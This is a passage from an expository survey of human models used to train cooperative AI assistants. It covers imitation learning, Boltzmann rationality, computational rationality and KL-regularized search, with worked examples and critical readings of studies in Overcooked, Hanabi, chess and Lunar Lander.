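The most direct remedy for missing situations is to record them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), does this in rounds. The first clone learns from the expert's own play. The clone then plays, the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached, and the next clone learns from the old and new examples together. If the expert can recover quickly from the clone's mistakes, the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

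They tested DAgger in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with a human expert steering on a track that floats in space. A clone trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, however many laps it learned from, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the clone almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, querying the expert is no better than plain cloning.

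The goal of these experiments was a policy that could drive or play well, not a training partner for an assistant. Carroll and colleagues proposed a version for human models but did not try it in that study. People would regularly play with the current assistant, and the researchers would refit the clone to the new games. These games would cover the situations that the assistant creates, but not all of those that result from the clone's mistakes, since people do not make the same mistakes. Each new assistant could also expose new weaknesses in the clone, so the researchers might have to recruit people many times. The Minecraft task provides some indirect support for the idea, since Laidlaw and colleagues' most accurate clones learned from recordings of people working both with an assistant and alone.

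### Starting from competent play

Researchers can also get more out of the data they already have. A new neural network starts with random weights, so it has to learn from human recordings both how the game works and how people play it. Yang and colleagues argue that this wastes scarce data, since people are usually closer to playing optimally than to playing at random. They first trained an agent in self-play on kitchens drawn from about 10¹³ possible layouts. They then used its weights, which they call an "optimal behavior prior", as the starting point for a clone.

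Their "human" data came from a simulated person, a program that chose its next task, planned a route and followed it. It waited on half of all steps, because real players wait about that often in this fast game. The researchers recorded one game in each of 40 kitchens and tested the clones in five others. They also gave the clones the full state of the kitchen, because features that work in every layout would be very hard to design by hand.

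The ordinary clone began the task but then got stuck, and it scored zero in all five test kitchens. The clone that started from self-play weights completed deliveries, and its score was much closer to the simulated person's. Yet the ordinary clone predicted new data slightly better, with a cross-entropy of 1.60 against 1.70. A third clone, made by training only the last layer of the self-play network, had a cross-entropy of 1.61 and also scored well.

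Yang and colleagues traced this to waiting, the most common action. The ordinary clone could lower its loss by overestimating how often the person waits, without learning the less frequent actions that make soup. Cross-entropy averages over all steps, but a few rare steps can decide whether a soup gets made. Similarly, when the researchers fitted their simulated people to real recordings, the version that came closest to human scores had a cross-entropy of 3.19, worse than guessing all six actions with equal probability. A low prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that a clone will make a good training partner.

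The researchers also trained assistants with each kind of clone and tested them with the simulated person. The assistants trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all the kitchens, sometimes by small margins. The assistant trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a plain self-play agent. In the 2019 study, training with a clone had beaten self-play, so whether a clone is better than no human data seems to depend on how good the clone is.

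The test favored the method, however, because the simulated person in the main experiments was close to optimal apart from the pauses. A network that started with near-optimal play had little left to learn except when to pause. Preliminary experiments with two other simulated people, whose choices had added noise, gave similar results. Yang and colleagues did not test the method with real people, whose conventions may differ from those of self-play agents. A clone that starts from self-play weights may well keep the self-play agent's conventions in situations that the recordings don't cover.

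Artificial data can also help with the shortage of recordings. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports that partner simulators fitted only to limited human data easily end up in unfamiliar situations and become brittle. Its method first trains the simulator on large amounts of artificial play, then shifts it toward the human examples.

### Imitators that vary between games

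Even with a better starting point, a clone can still average over different people. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) addresses this with MIMIC, a system that adds a short description of the player's current approach between the situation and the action. The paper calls this description "inner speech", after a psychological theory that people guide their actions by talking to themselves.

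For MIMIC's training, a vision-language model viewed recordings of play eight at a time, as short animations, and wrote phrases describing how the behaviors differed. A second model converted each phrase into a list of numbers. MIMIC then learned from the recordings to generate such a list given the last several frames of play, and to choose an action given the situation and the list. In use, it draws a new list at random at fixed intervals and keeps it until the next draw. Games that begin identically can therefore develop differently, while the player's style stays consistent between draws. A designer can also write the first description to request a particular kind of partner.

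Trivedi and colleagues compared MIMIC with a clone that had the same architecture but no inner speech, using a task in which a robot pushes one box into line with another. The version of MIMIC tuned for success completed the task 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the plain clone, but its behavior was less varied. The version tuned for variety was more varied than the plain clone and still succeeded 72% of the time. The language may account for only part of the improvement, because a version with random numbers in place of the descriptions also beat the plain clone, though by less.

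For Overcooked, Trivedi and colleagues paired each imitator with the 2019 human proxy for 100 games. MIMIC averaged 152 points in Cramped Room, against 116 for the plain clone, and 228 against 216 in Asymmetric Advantages. MIMIC therefore cooperates better with a cloned partner, but a higher score doesn't mean it imitates people more faithfully, since a self-play agent can outscore people while behaving nothing like them. They also report that MIMIC's mix of actions stayed close to that in the recordings, which is better evidence of resemblance. They did not test it in Overcooked with real people. They suggest using MIMIC as a training partner for new assistants, but their Overcooked experiments measured only how well MIMIC itself played.

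## Human models derived from a reward (Boltzmann rationality and its successors)

A clone usually needs new recordings for a new kitchen. If researchers know what a person is trying to achieve, they can instead calculate what a sensible person would do. But people don't always take the best action, so the calculation has to allow for mistakes. Boltzmann rationality assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and that large mistakes are much rarer than small ones.

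### The Boltzmann formula

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, state the model for a whole trajectory τ, which is a sequence of states and actions:

p(τ) ∝ exp(β Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)).

The sum is the trajectory's total discounted reward, and β is the rationality coefficient. If β is 0, every trajectory is equally likely. As β approaches infinity, the probability concentrates on the best trajectory. Laidlaw and Dragan trace the model to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* and a 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues. The name comes from physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability that a system has a certain energy at a certain temperature.

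Suppose a person can walk to work by three routes, which take 10, 12 and 15 minutes. The reward is minus the number of minutes, and β is 0.5 per minute. If the shortest route has a weight of 1, the 12-minute route has a weight of exp(−0.5 × 2) = 0.37 and the 15-minute route has a weight of exp(−0.5 × 5) = 0.08. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.45, gives the probability that the person takes each route, which is about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06 respectively.

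The probabilities depend only on the differences in reward, so routes of 100, 102 and 105 minutes would get the same three probabilities, although most people would be less likely to notice two extra minutes on such a long walk. The value of β also depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore can't estimate β from a person's choices unless they already know the reward behind them, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

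*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes two justifications for the formula. The first is that the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all the distributions that match certain facts about a person's behavior, such as the average reward they earn, so it assumes the least beyond those facts. The second is that finding the best option takes effort, and people with limited energy will sometimes settle for a worse one.

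### From trajectories to a policy

A game like Overcooked has too many possible trajectories to list. With six actions available at each of 400 steps, a single cook has about 10³¹¹ possible action sequences, so a practical model has to work one step at a time.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to do this. They describe a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is the entropy of the person's choice, which is 0 when one action is certain and log 6 when six actions are equally likely. With a weight of 1/β on the bonus, the best policy is

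π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted reward and entropy bonuses that the person can expect afterward.

In the commute example, β is 0.5, so each unit of entropy is worth 2 minutes. Always taking the shortest route takes 10 minutes and earns no bonus, for a total of −10. Choosing all three routes equally often takes 12.33 minutes on average and earns a bonus of 2.20, for a total of −10.14. Using the Boltzmann probabilities takes 10.79 minutes on average and earns a bonus of 1.53, for a total of −9.26, which is the highest possible total.

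Many reinforcement learning algorithms already include an entropy bonus to keep the agent trying new actions. Researchers can therefore train an ordinary agent with a suitable bonus, a method called entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, and use the agent as a human model. This only approximates Boltzmann rationality, since a neural network rarely finds the exact optimum.

Gleave and Toyer prove that the step-by-step policy and the trajectory formula agree when the environment is deterministic. When the environment is random, multiplying the formula by the probability of each random event can wrongly predict reckless behavior. In their example, a person can take a safe path to a reward of 1, or a shortcut, one step shorter, that leads to the same reward half the time and to −100 the other half. If the person discounts the future heavily enough, the adapted formula predicts the shortcut,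 as though the person could choose the outcome. The step-by-step policy avoids this mistake because it averages over what might happen after each action.

These models are attractive because they need a reward but no recordings. In Overcooked the reward is clear, so researchers can build a human model for a new kitchen by training another agent. Laidlaw and colleagues also used reward-based models in Minecraft. If the reward is unknown but has only a few adjustable parameters, researchers may be able to infer it from a little data from other environments. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that with a very flexible reward, the method becomes equivalent to imitation learning and loses its advantage.

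### Choosing β

Researchers have often set β to 1 or another fixed value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it is better to measure β. Their method gives a person a known goal, records their actions, and finds the β that makes those actions most likely. A simulated robot then used this β to infer an unknown goal from the person's behavior in a grid world.

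Fitting β helped most when the person made many mistakes. Setting it too high hurt much more than setting it too low. In the commute, a person who only wants to arrive early takes the 12-minute route with a probability of 0.25 if β is 0.5, but about 1 in 22,000 if β is 5. An assistant that assumes the higher value would treat one absent-minded walk as almost conclusive evidence that the person wants something else. An assistant that assumes too low a value learns more slowly but is less likely to become confident in a wrong conclusion.

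A designer can also limit the damage by adding a constant error rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. With β at 5, the 12-minute route would have a probability of about 0.03, so one trip along it would be weaker evidence.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with consistent biases. Fitting β helped with people who cared too little about the future, but not with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. In a study with seven real people, the researchers used slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult, and fitting β improved what the robot learned from them. It made little difference when people compared two finished routes, a task they did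 almost perfectly. Seven participants are too few to show much about how people's biases differ.

### Why a habit defeats the model

Suppose the person in the example walks the 12-minute route four days in a row. On the fifth day, the Boltzmann model still gives the shortest route a probability of 0.69 and the 12-minute route 0.25. It assumes that, given the current state, a person's next choice is independent of everything they did before. Each morning begins in the same state, so the previous four choices don't change the model's prediction.

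Laidlaw and Dragan call this kind of behavior systematic suboptimality, meaning that the person repeatedly departs from the best action in the same way rather than at random. For such a person, the model's predictions can be worse than guessing. Its cross-entropy is 1.37 per day, compared with 1.10 for a model that assigns equal probability to all three routes.

Lowering β hardly helps. The β that best fits someone who always takes the 12-minute route is about 0.08, which gives that route a probability of only 0.34. A non-negative β can't make a longer route more likely than a shorter one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects more generally that random noise can't account for all the ways people fall short of optimal behavior.

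One could change the reward instead and conclude that the person likes the 12-minute route. That may be true if, for instance, the route goes through a park. But if the person has never tried the alternatives, an assistant that reached this conclusion would have no reason to mention the faster route.

Some researchers have let β vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a separate value β(s) for each state, so that the model can treat a person as reliable in familiar situations and erratic in difficult ones. Lerner did not run the planned comparisons with human data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality does not itself model learning, but that a rising β could represent someone who explores at first and later settles on the best option.

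*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β for each human judgment of a language model's answers. Another language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the judgment, and β falls toward 0 as this probability rises. In training data where biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one, the method produced a model that was less likely to prefer biased answers. This works because bad judgments can be ignored in training, but a model of a partner has to include the partner's bad habits to predict what they will do next.

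### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the Boltzmann formula to policies instead of trajectories:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. This is the Boltzmann policy distribution. It assumes that each person has a policy and sticks to it, and that better policies are more common than worse ones. A person's actions are then evidence about which policy they have, so they also help predict what the person will do later.

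To redo the commute this way, suppose there are only three possible policies. Each is a habit of taking one route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The habits lead to average walks of 10.35, 12.05 and 14.6 minutes. If J is the return for one day and β is still 0.5, their initial probabilities are 0.65, 0.28 and 0.08. (Adding up the return over many days would make the worse habits much rarer, unless β were smaller.)

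After one walk along the 12-minute route, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of that habit by 0.9 and the probabilities of the other two by 0.05. After rescaling so that the three add up to 1, the 12-minute habit has probability 0.87, and the model predicts the same route for the next day with probability 0.79. After four such days, the probability of the habit is close to 1, and the model predicts the 12-minute route with probability 0.90 and the shortest route with probability 0.05.

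The result depends on the assumption that people follow their habits 90% of the time. If every policy in the example were almost random, four days of walks would reveal little. In the full method, the parameter α controls how consistent policies tend to be before accounting for the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan chose a low value, which favors policies that concentrate on one or two actions in each state.

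A real game has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained one neural network to represent all of them. The network receives the state of the game and a latent vector, a list of random numbers that stays the same for the whole game. Each latent vector makes the network behave like a different player. In a small grid world where an agent carried apples around an obstacle, one number came to control which side of the obstacle the agent passed on the way to the tree, and another controlled which side it passed on the way back. For Overcooked, they used 1,000 numbers.

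Training has to make these players competent without making them all alike. The objective is to maximize the average of

β J(π) − d(π),

where d(π) is a score from a second network, which learns to distinguish the generated policies from random ones. Subtracting this score penalizes the generated policies for being too easy to tell apart from random ones, which keeps them from collapsing onto a single way of playing.

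Predicting a particular person's actions requires inferring which latent vectors fit what that person has done so far. Laidlaw and Dragan first tried to calculate this directly, but their approximation was slow and could not represent two very different explanations at once. They got better predictions by drawing 50,000 policies from the distribution, recording a game with each, and training a sequence model to predict the next action from everything earlier in the game. The sequence model learned to recognize habits without training on any human games.

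### Predicting and helping cooks

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on Carroll's team's recordings of pairs of people playing in the Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination kitchens. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as a behavior-cloned model. The ordinary Boltzmann model and a self-play agent did no better than random guessing. In one example from each kitchen, a player kept returning to the same position and making the same inefficient move. The new model came to predict that move, while the ordinary Boltzmann model kept predicting a better one.

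The comparison with random guessing understates how well the ordinary Boltzmann model predicts people. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model could score well just by expecting people to wait. For this reason, a version of the new method that used no information about the reward seemed at first to rival the clone. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the "stay" actions, that version did poorly and the ordinary Boltzmann model looked better than before. The policy distribution and the clone still predicted people best, so the policy distribution does capture something about how people play, although it predicted the exact action slightly less often than the clone did.

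The model also depended somewhat on human data. Laidlaw and Dragan did not train it on recordings, but they rejected a shorter latent vector because it did not seem flexible enough to capture human behavior. During training, the same policy controlled both cooks, so J measured how well a habit works when the partner shares it, which real partners often don't.

They then trained assistants with each human model and tested them with a cloned human proxy. For the policy distribution, they drew a new partner for every practice game. Assistants trained this way did better than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model in all three kitchens. They also came close to an assistant trained with a clone, but fell short of it in Forced Coordination.

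Giving the assistant a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference. This is surprising because the main point of the model is that past actions reveal a partner's habits, so an assistant that remembers them should be able to adapt. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that assistants with memory were harder to train. The proxy may also have had few stable habits, since a clone blends the habits of many players. If memory did not help, most of the benefit must have come from practicing with many consistent but imperfect partners. The experiment did not include real people as partners.

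Both Boltzmann models assume that people are usually close to optimal. The policy distribution starts with a very low probability for any habit that greatly reduces reward, so more evidence is needed to infer that a person has it. Neither model explains why people have the habits they do.

### People who do their best within limits

Some apparent mistakes are sensible given what a person can remember, see or do in time. A theory called computational rationality models people as maximizing reward within such limits. The modeler has to specify the limits but not the errors, which follow from them.

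*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies the idea to memory. Its simulated person starts in a corridor, looks into a room to see an object, and then has to walk to the end of the corridor that has the same object. At each step, every remembered sighting of the object has a certain probability of being forgotten. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find the best policy for each rate of forgetting.

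Changing only the model's probability of forgetting produces four different behaviors in the simulated person. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they look for longer to store more sightings. At 70%, they sometimes forget on the way and go back to check. At 100%, they guess without looking.

This also lets an assistant choose a suitable kind of help. Zhu and colleagues trained one that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them what to do for a larger penalty. It mostly left people with good memories alone, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful people, and more often gave instructions to people who forgot almost at once. The Boltzmann policy distribution could learn that someone often turns back, but it cannot represent that a reminder would make this unnecessary. However,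 all the people in these experiments were simulated, and the assistant already knew the goal and how their memory worked, except for how quickly they forgot.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) models physical limits using *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. In this version, the assistant controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

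To build the partners, they trained agents to fly the whole craft under three kinds of human limitation:

- **Reaction time.** The agent sees the game with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect.
- **Recovery.** After starting an action, the agent must wait an average of 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start another. Psychologists call this a refractory period.
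- **Perception.** The agent notices a change in speed or tilt only if it is large enough. The threshold is based on Weber's law, which holds that the smallest change people can detect is a fixed proportion of the original amount. A slow change builds up until the agent notices it.

Like human reaction times, the delays vary at random and are occasionally long. Each partner also has its own average delays and eyesight, so the partners differ because of their limits rather than because they were given different rewards. Simmons and colleagues trained the assistant with a pool of 45 such partners, whose policies were fixed.

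In a small pilot, 20 people new to the game each flew the whole craft alone ten times. The researchers compared them with constrained and unconstrained agents on 22 measures, such as how long they held each key. On a combined measure of distance, the constrained agents were closer to the people (4.12) than the unconstrained agents were (7.41). The constrained agents were still easy to tell from people, since two random halves of the human group were typically about 1.19 apart.

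The constrained agents matched people very closely in some details. People held the side-thruster keys for 299 milliseconds on average, compared with 280 for the constrained agents and 47 for the unconstrained ones. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the constrained agents took only 131. This is shorter than the agents' total reaction delay, so they had probably learned to start correcting in advance. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the agents still receive an unfiltered signal of how fast the craft is rotating, from which they could work out the tilt. People's scores also varied much more than the constrained agents' scores.

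The researchers compared their assistant with three others: one trained with partners from population-based training, one trained with partners from fictitious co-play, and one that learned jointly with a single partner. They trained ten copies of each assistant and tested them with new partners of all four kinds. The average scores were as follows.

| Assistant's training partners | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | Difference |
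| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitively constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population-based | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Joint learning | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Only the assistant trained with constrained partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it was trained with. This is less impressive than it looks, because constrained partners were the hardest for every assistant to work with, and switching to any other kind made the task easier.

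A fairer comparison uses only partners of kinds that neither assistant had trained with. Here the assistant trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points lower than the population-based assistant and 4.0 points higher than the fictitious co-play assistant, but both differences were well within the range of chance. It beat the jointly trained assistant by 27.5 points. When the partners were constrained, it beat the fictitious co-play assistant by 20.8 points, but its 10.5-point lead over the population-based assistant could have been due to chance.

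Training with slow and imprecise partners therefore did not make the assistant worse with capable ones. If real people resemble the constrained partners, this training may also prepare the assistant better for working with people than fictitious co-play does. Simmons and colleagues had not yet tested any of the assistants with people when they published these results, but they plan a study in which 100 participants will each play with all four kinds of assistant. The study will also show whether the assistants rank the same with people as with simulated partners.

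## Human models that plan but stay close to human play (KL regularization)

A reward-based model can miss people's habits and conventions. A clone learns them, but in games that require planning it often plays worse than the people it copies.

Maia is a family of neural networks that predict the moves of chess players at a given skill level, trained on games from the website Lichess. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strongest version, Maia1900, plays clearly worse than the players rated 1900 to 1999 whose games it learned from, except in "bullet" chess, where players have so little time that they rely on intuition. This suggests that the network plays worse because it doesn't plan. People work out what will happen several moves ahead, while the network chooses a move from the current position without looking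 ahead. The weakest Maia models can outplay the people they imitate, because favoring the most common move leaves out many individual mistakes.

Programs that plan without human data can play very differently from people. For example, AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go through self-play, makes many moves that people find hard to understand. KL regularization combines planning with imitation. The planner maximizes reward minus a penalty for straying from an anchor policy, which is cloned from human data.

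### Reward minus a penalty

Let Q(a) be the total reward a player can expect after taking action a, and let anchor(a) be the probability that the anchor policy gives to that action. The planner looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ anchor), where KL(π ‖ anchor) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / anchor(a)).

The KL divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The regularization strength λ is the weight on the KL penalty.

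At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must be the same for every action. Calling this common value c gives

Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / anchor(a)) − λ = c.

Solving for π(a) gives anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) × exp(−1 − c/λ). The last factor is the same for all actions and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

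π(a) ∝ anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose the clone chooses action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, but A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. With λ at 10, A has a weight of 0.8 × exp(0.1) = 0.88 and B has a weight of 0.2 × exp(0.2) = 0.24, so the probability of A is 78%, close to the clone's 80%. The probability of A falls to 60% with λ at 1 and to 7% with λ at 0.25. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.72.

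If every action has the same anchor probability, the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ. The anchor lets the model represent habits that Boltzmann rationality cannot, such as the commuter always walking the 12-minute route. If the anchor gives this route a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05, and λ = 2 (equivalent to β = 0.5), the model predicts that the commuter will take it with a probability of 0.86.

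The formula also keeps human conventions that don't affect reward. If going clockwise and counterclockwise around a kitchen have the same value, for example, the exponential factors cancel and the two actions keep the ratio they have in the human data. The planner departs from human play only where it can gain reward. The size of the departure is also limited. Copying the anchor carries no penalty, and the best policy must do at least as well as copying, so its penalty can't be larger than the extra reward it earns.

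A planner anchored to a clone of human play keeps some of the clone's flaws. If the clone gives an action zero probability, so does the planner, however valuable the action is. And if the clone blends players with different habits, the planner starts from the same blend.

### Tree search with a human prior

To use the formula, a planner has to estimate Q. In chess and Go it can do this with Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method in AlphaZero. The program runs many simulations from the current position. In each one, it follows a path through the tree of possible moves, reaches a new position, and uses a neural network to estimate how good that position is. At each step along the path it picks the move with the highest value of

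Q(a) + c_PUCT × prior(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)),

where N is the number of earlier simulations that passed through this position, n(a) is how many of them tried move a, and prior(a) is the probability that a policy network gives to the move. The second term favors moves that the network considers likely and that the search has rarely tried. When the simulations are finished, the program chooses moves in proportion to how often it tried them.

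The constant c_PUCT has much the same role as λ. If it is very large, the search tries moves about as often as the prior would choose them. If it is close to zero, the search concentrates on the moves that look best. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, make this precise. They prove that the share of simulations spent on each move approximates the policy that maximizes

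Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(prior ‖ π), with λ = c_PUCT × √N / (N + number of moves).

Once there are more simulations than moves, λ shrinks as the search continues, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. With 30 legal moves and c_PUCT at 2, λ is about 0.18 after 50 simulations and 0.06 after 1,000. A longer search with the same c_PUCT therefore moves further from the prior, so a researcher who wants a human-like player has to choose c_PUCT and the number of simulations together.

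The KL divergence in this objective runs in the other direction, from the prior to the new policy. KL(π ‖ anchor) becomes infinite if the planner uses an action that the anchor never takes, whereas KL(prior ‖ π) becomes infinite if the planner never uses an action that the prior sometimes takes, so it does more to stop the planner from dropping human moves. The solution also has a different form, π(a) = λ × prior(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with actions A and B, A's probability is 0.78 with λ at 10, 0.55 with λ at 1 and 0.19 with λ at 0.25, compared with 0.78, 0.60 and 0.07 under the earlier objective. Jacob and colleagues did not find that the exact form mattered much in their experiments.

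In AlphaZero the prior comes from self-play. Jacob and colleagues replaced it with networks that imitate people, so the prior pulls the search toward human moves. For chess they used three Maia models, each trained on roughly 10 million games. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They then measured how often the program's most likely move was the one a person had played, both for the imitation network alone and after a search of 50 simulations. The percentages were as follows.

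| Players predicted | Clone alone | c_PUCT = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The best setting raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest chess players, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for the weakest. These gains are small but larger than the margin of error of about 0.1 points. The results also fit the idea that clones lack planning, since planning helped most with the players who presumably plan the most, and the best c_PUCT was lower for these players.

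The search improved strength far more than prediction. With some settings, it won over 90% of games against the clone while predicting people better than the clone did. A somewhat stronger player can therefore be a better human model, but only up to a point, because accuracy fell below the clone's in every row when c_PUCT was 0.5. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, so they could not check whether any setting matched the strength of the players it was predicting. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same kind of search to build a human model for Minecraft.

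### Three uses of the penalty in Hanabi

A human-like partner matters more in Hanabi, a cooperative game, than in chess or Go. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, played by people of all levels. The average score was 15.88. A clone trained on these games averaged 19.72 when it always took its most likely action and played with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues still expected the clone to be a poor model of strong players, and they worried that an assistant trained with it would learn to exploit its errors.

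Their method, piKL3, uses KL regularization at three points.

**A human model with a range of skill.** Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games in which both players planned with the clone as their anchor. A neural network predicted which cards each player was likely to hold. For each legal action, the program sampled hands from these predictions, simulated the rest of the game, and used the average result as Q. Each player drew a value of λ from a distribution centered on 1, 2, 5 or 10. The computation took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. A new network then learned to imitate the simulated players, with the approximate λ as an extra input. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored 21.81 with λ set to 10 and 22.66 with λ set to 1.

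**A regularized best response.** They next used reinforcement learning to train an assistant with this human model as its partner. The assistant chose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log anchor(a), where the anchor was the original clone and λ was 0.1. A standard learner would maximize Q(a) alone. If the clone gives one action a probability of 90% and another 1%, the rarer action's Q-value must be at least 0.45 higher for the assistant to choose it (0.1 × log 90 = 0.45). This discourages odd actions that bring only a tiny gain.

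**Regularized search during play.** Real people can still take the game into situations that the assistant has never encountered, where its choices may be very bad. Before each move, piKL3 therefore runs another search, this time anchored to the assistant's own trained policy, with λ at 2. An action with a 1% probability under that policy has to be worth about 9 points more to overtake one with a 90% probability. The search rarely changes the assistant's choice except to avoid a disaster, such as a third wrong play.

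### Tests with Hanabi players

The baseline was an ordinary best response to the clone, trained without regularization. It scored 23.19 with the clone it had trained with, which is suspiciously high because the clone scored only 19.72 with a copy of itself. The regularized assistant scored 23.34 with a human model whose self-play score was 22.66, so its team was only 0.15 points ahead even though its partner was about 3 points stronger. A good assistant can partly make up for a weak partner, for example by giving clearer hints, but the partner's own mistakes should still lower the team's score. Hu and colleagues suspected that the baseline had overfitted, meaning that it had learned to get good play from this particular network in ways that would not work with a person.

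In the first study, 56 people each played one game with the baseline, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which was which. The experts had each played for more than 500 hours. The average scores were as follows.

| Players (number) | With an expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
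| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both programs scored higher on average than the human experts did with the same players. One likely reason is that many of these players did not know the experts' conventions. But the standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so even piKL3's lead of 2.64 points over the experts is not conclusive.

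The study does not establish that regularization helped. The two programs differed by 0.45 points per game, or about 25 points over 56 games, and the two newcomers account for 20 of those points. The programs were nearly level among the other 54 players. Beginners and intermediate players did slightly better with the baseline, and experts did better with piKL3. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they make sense because the first step had replaced the clone with models of stronger players.

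The second study tested whether piKL3 plays better with experts than the baseline does. Experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two programs, and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 21.21 points over 111 games with the baseline and 22.23 over 113 games with piKL3 (p = 0.097). They achieved the maximum score in 22.5% of games with the baseline and 31.9% with piKL3 (p = 0.058). The standard errors suggest that these p-values are from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The results are weak evidence that piKL3 is better with experts than the baseline.

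The results support the suspicion of overfitting, since the baseline scored about 2 points lower with human experts than with a clone of mostly weaker players. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which step caused any improvement.

### One λ for the person and another for the assistant

piKL3 applies the penalty to both the human model and the assistant, for different reasons. In the human model, the penalty keeps the simulated player realistic, so λ should be the value that best matches how people play. In the assistant, it keeps behavior understandable to a partner and discourages the assistant from exploiting errors in the human model. The assistant doesn't have to make human mistakes, so its λ can be much smaller.

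*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that uses one λ for the people it models and another for itself. Several familiar methods are special cases of this approach, each with a particular choice of the two values.

| λ for the modeled people | λ for the agent | Resulting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
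| Very large | Very large | A clone |
| Very large | 0 | A best response to a clone |
| 0 | 0 | A player that expects everyone to maximize reward, as in self-play |
| A range of values | Small | Bakhtin and colleagues' agent |

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but players need to support each other's units to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

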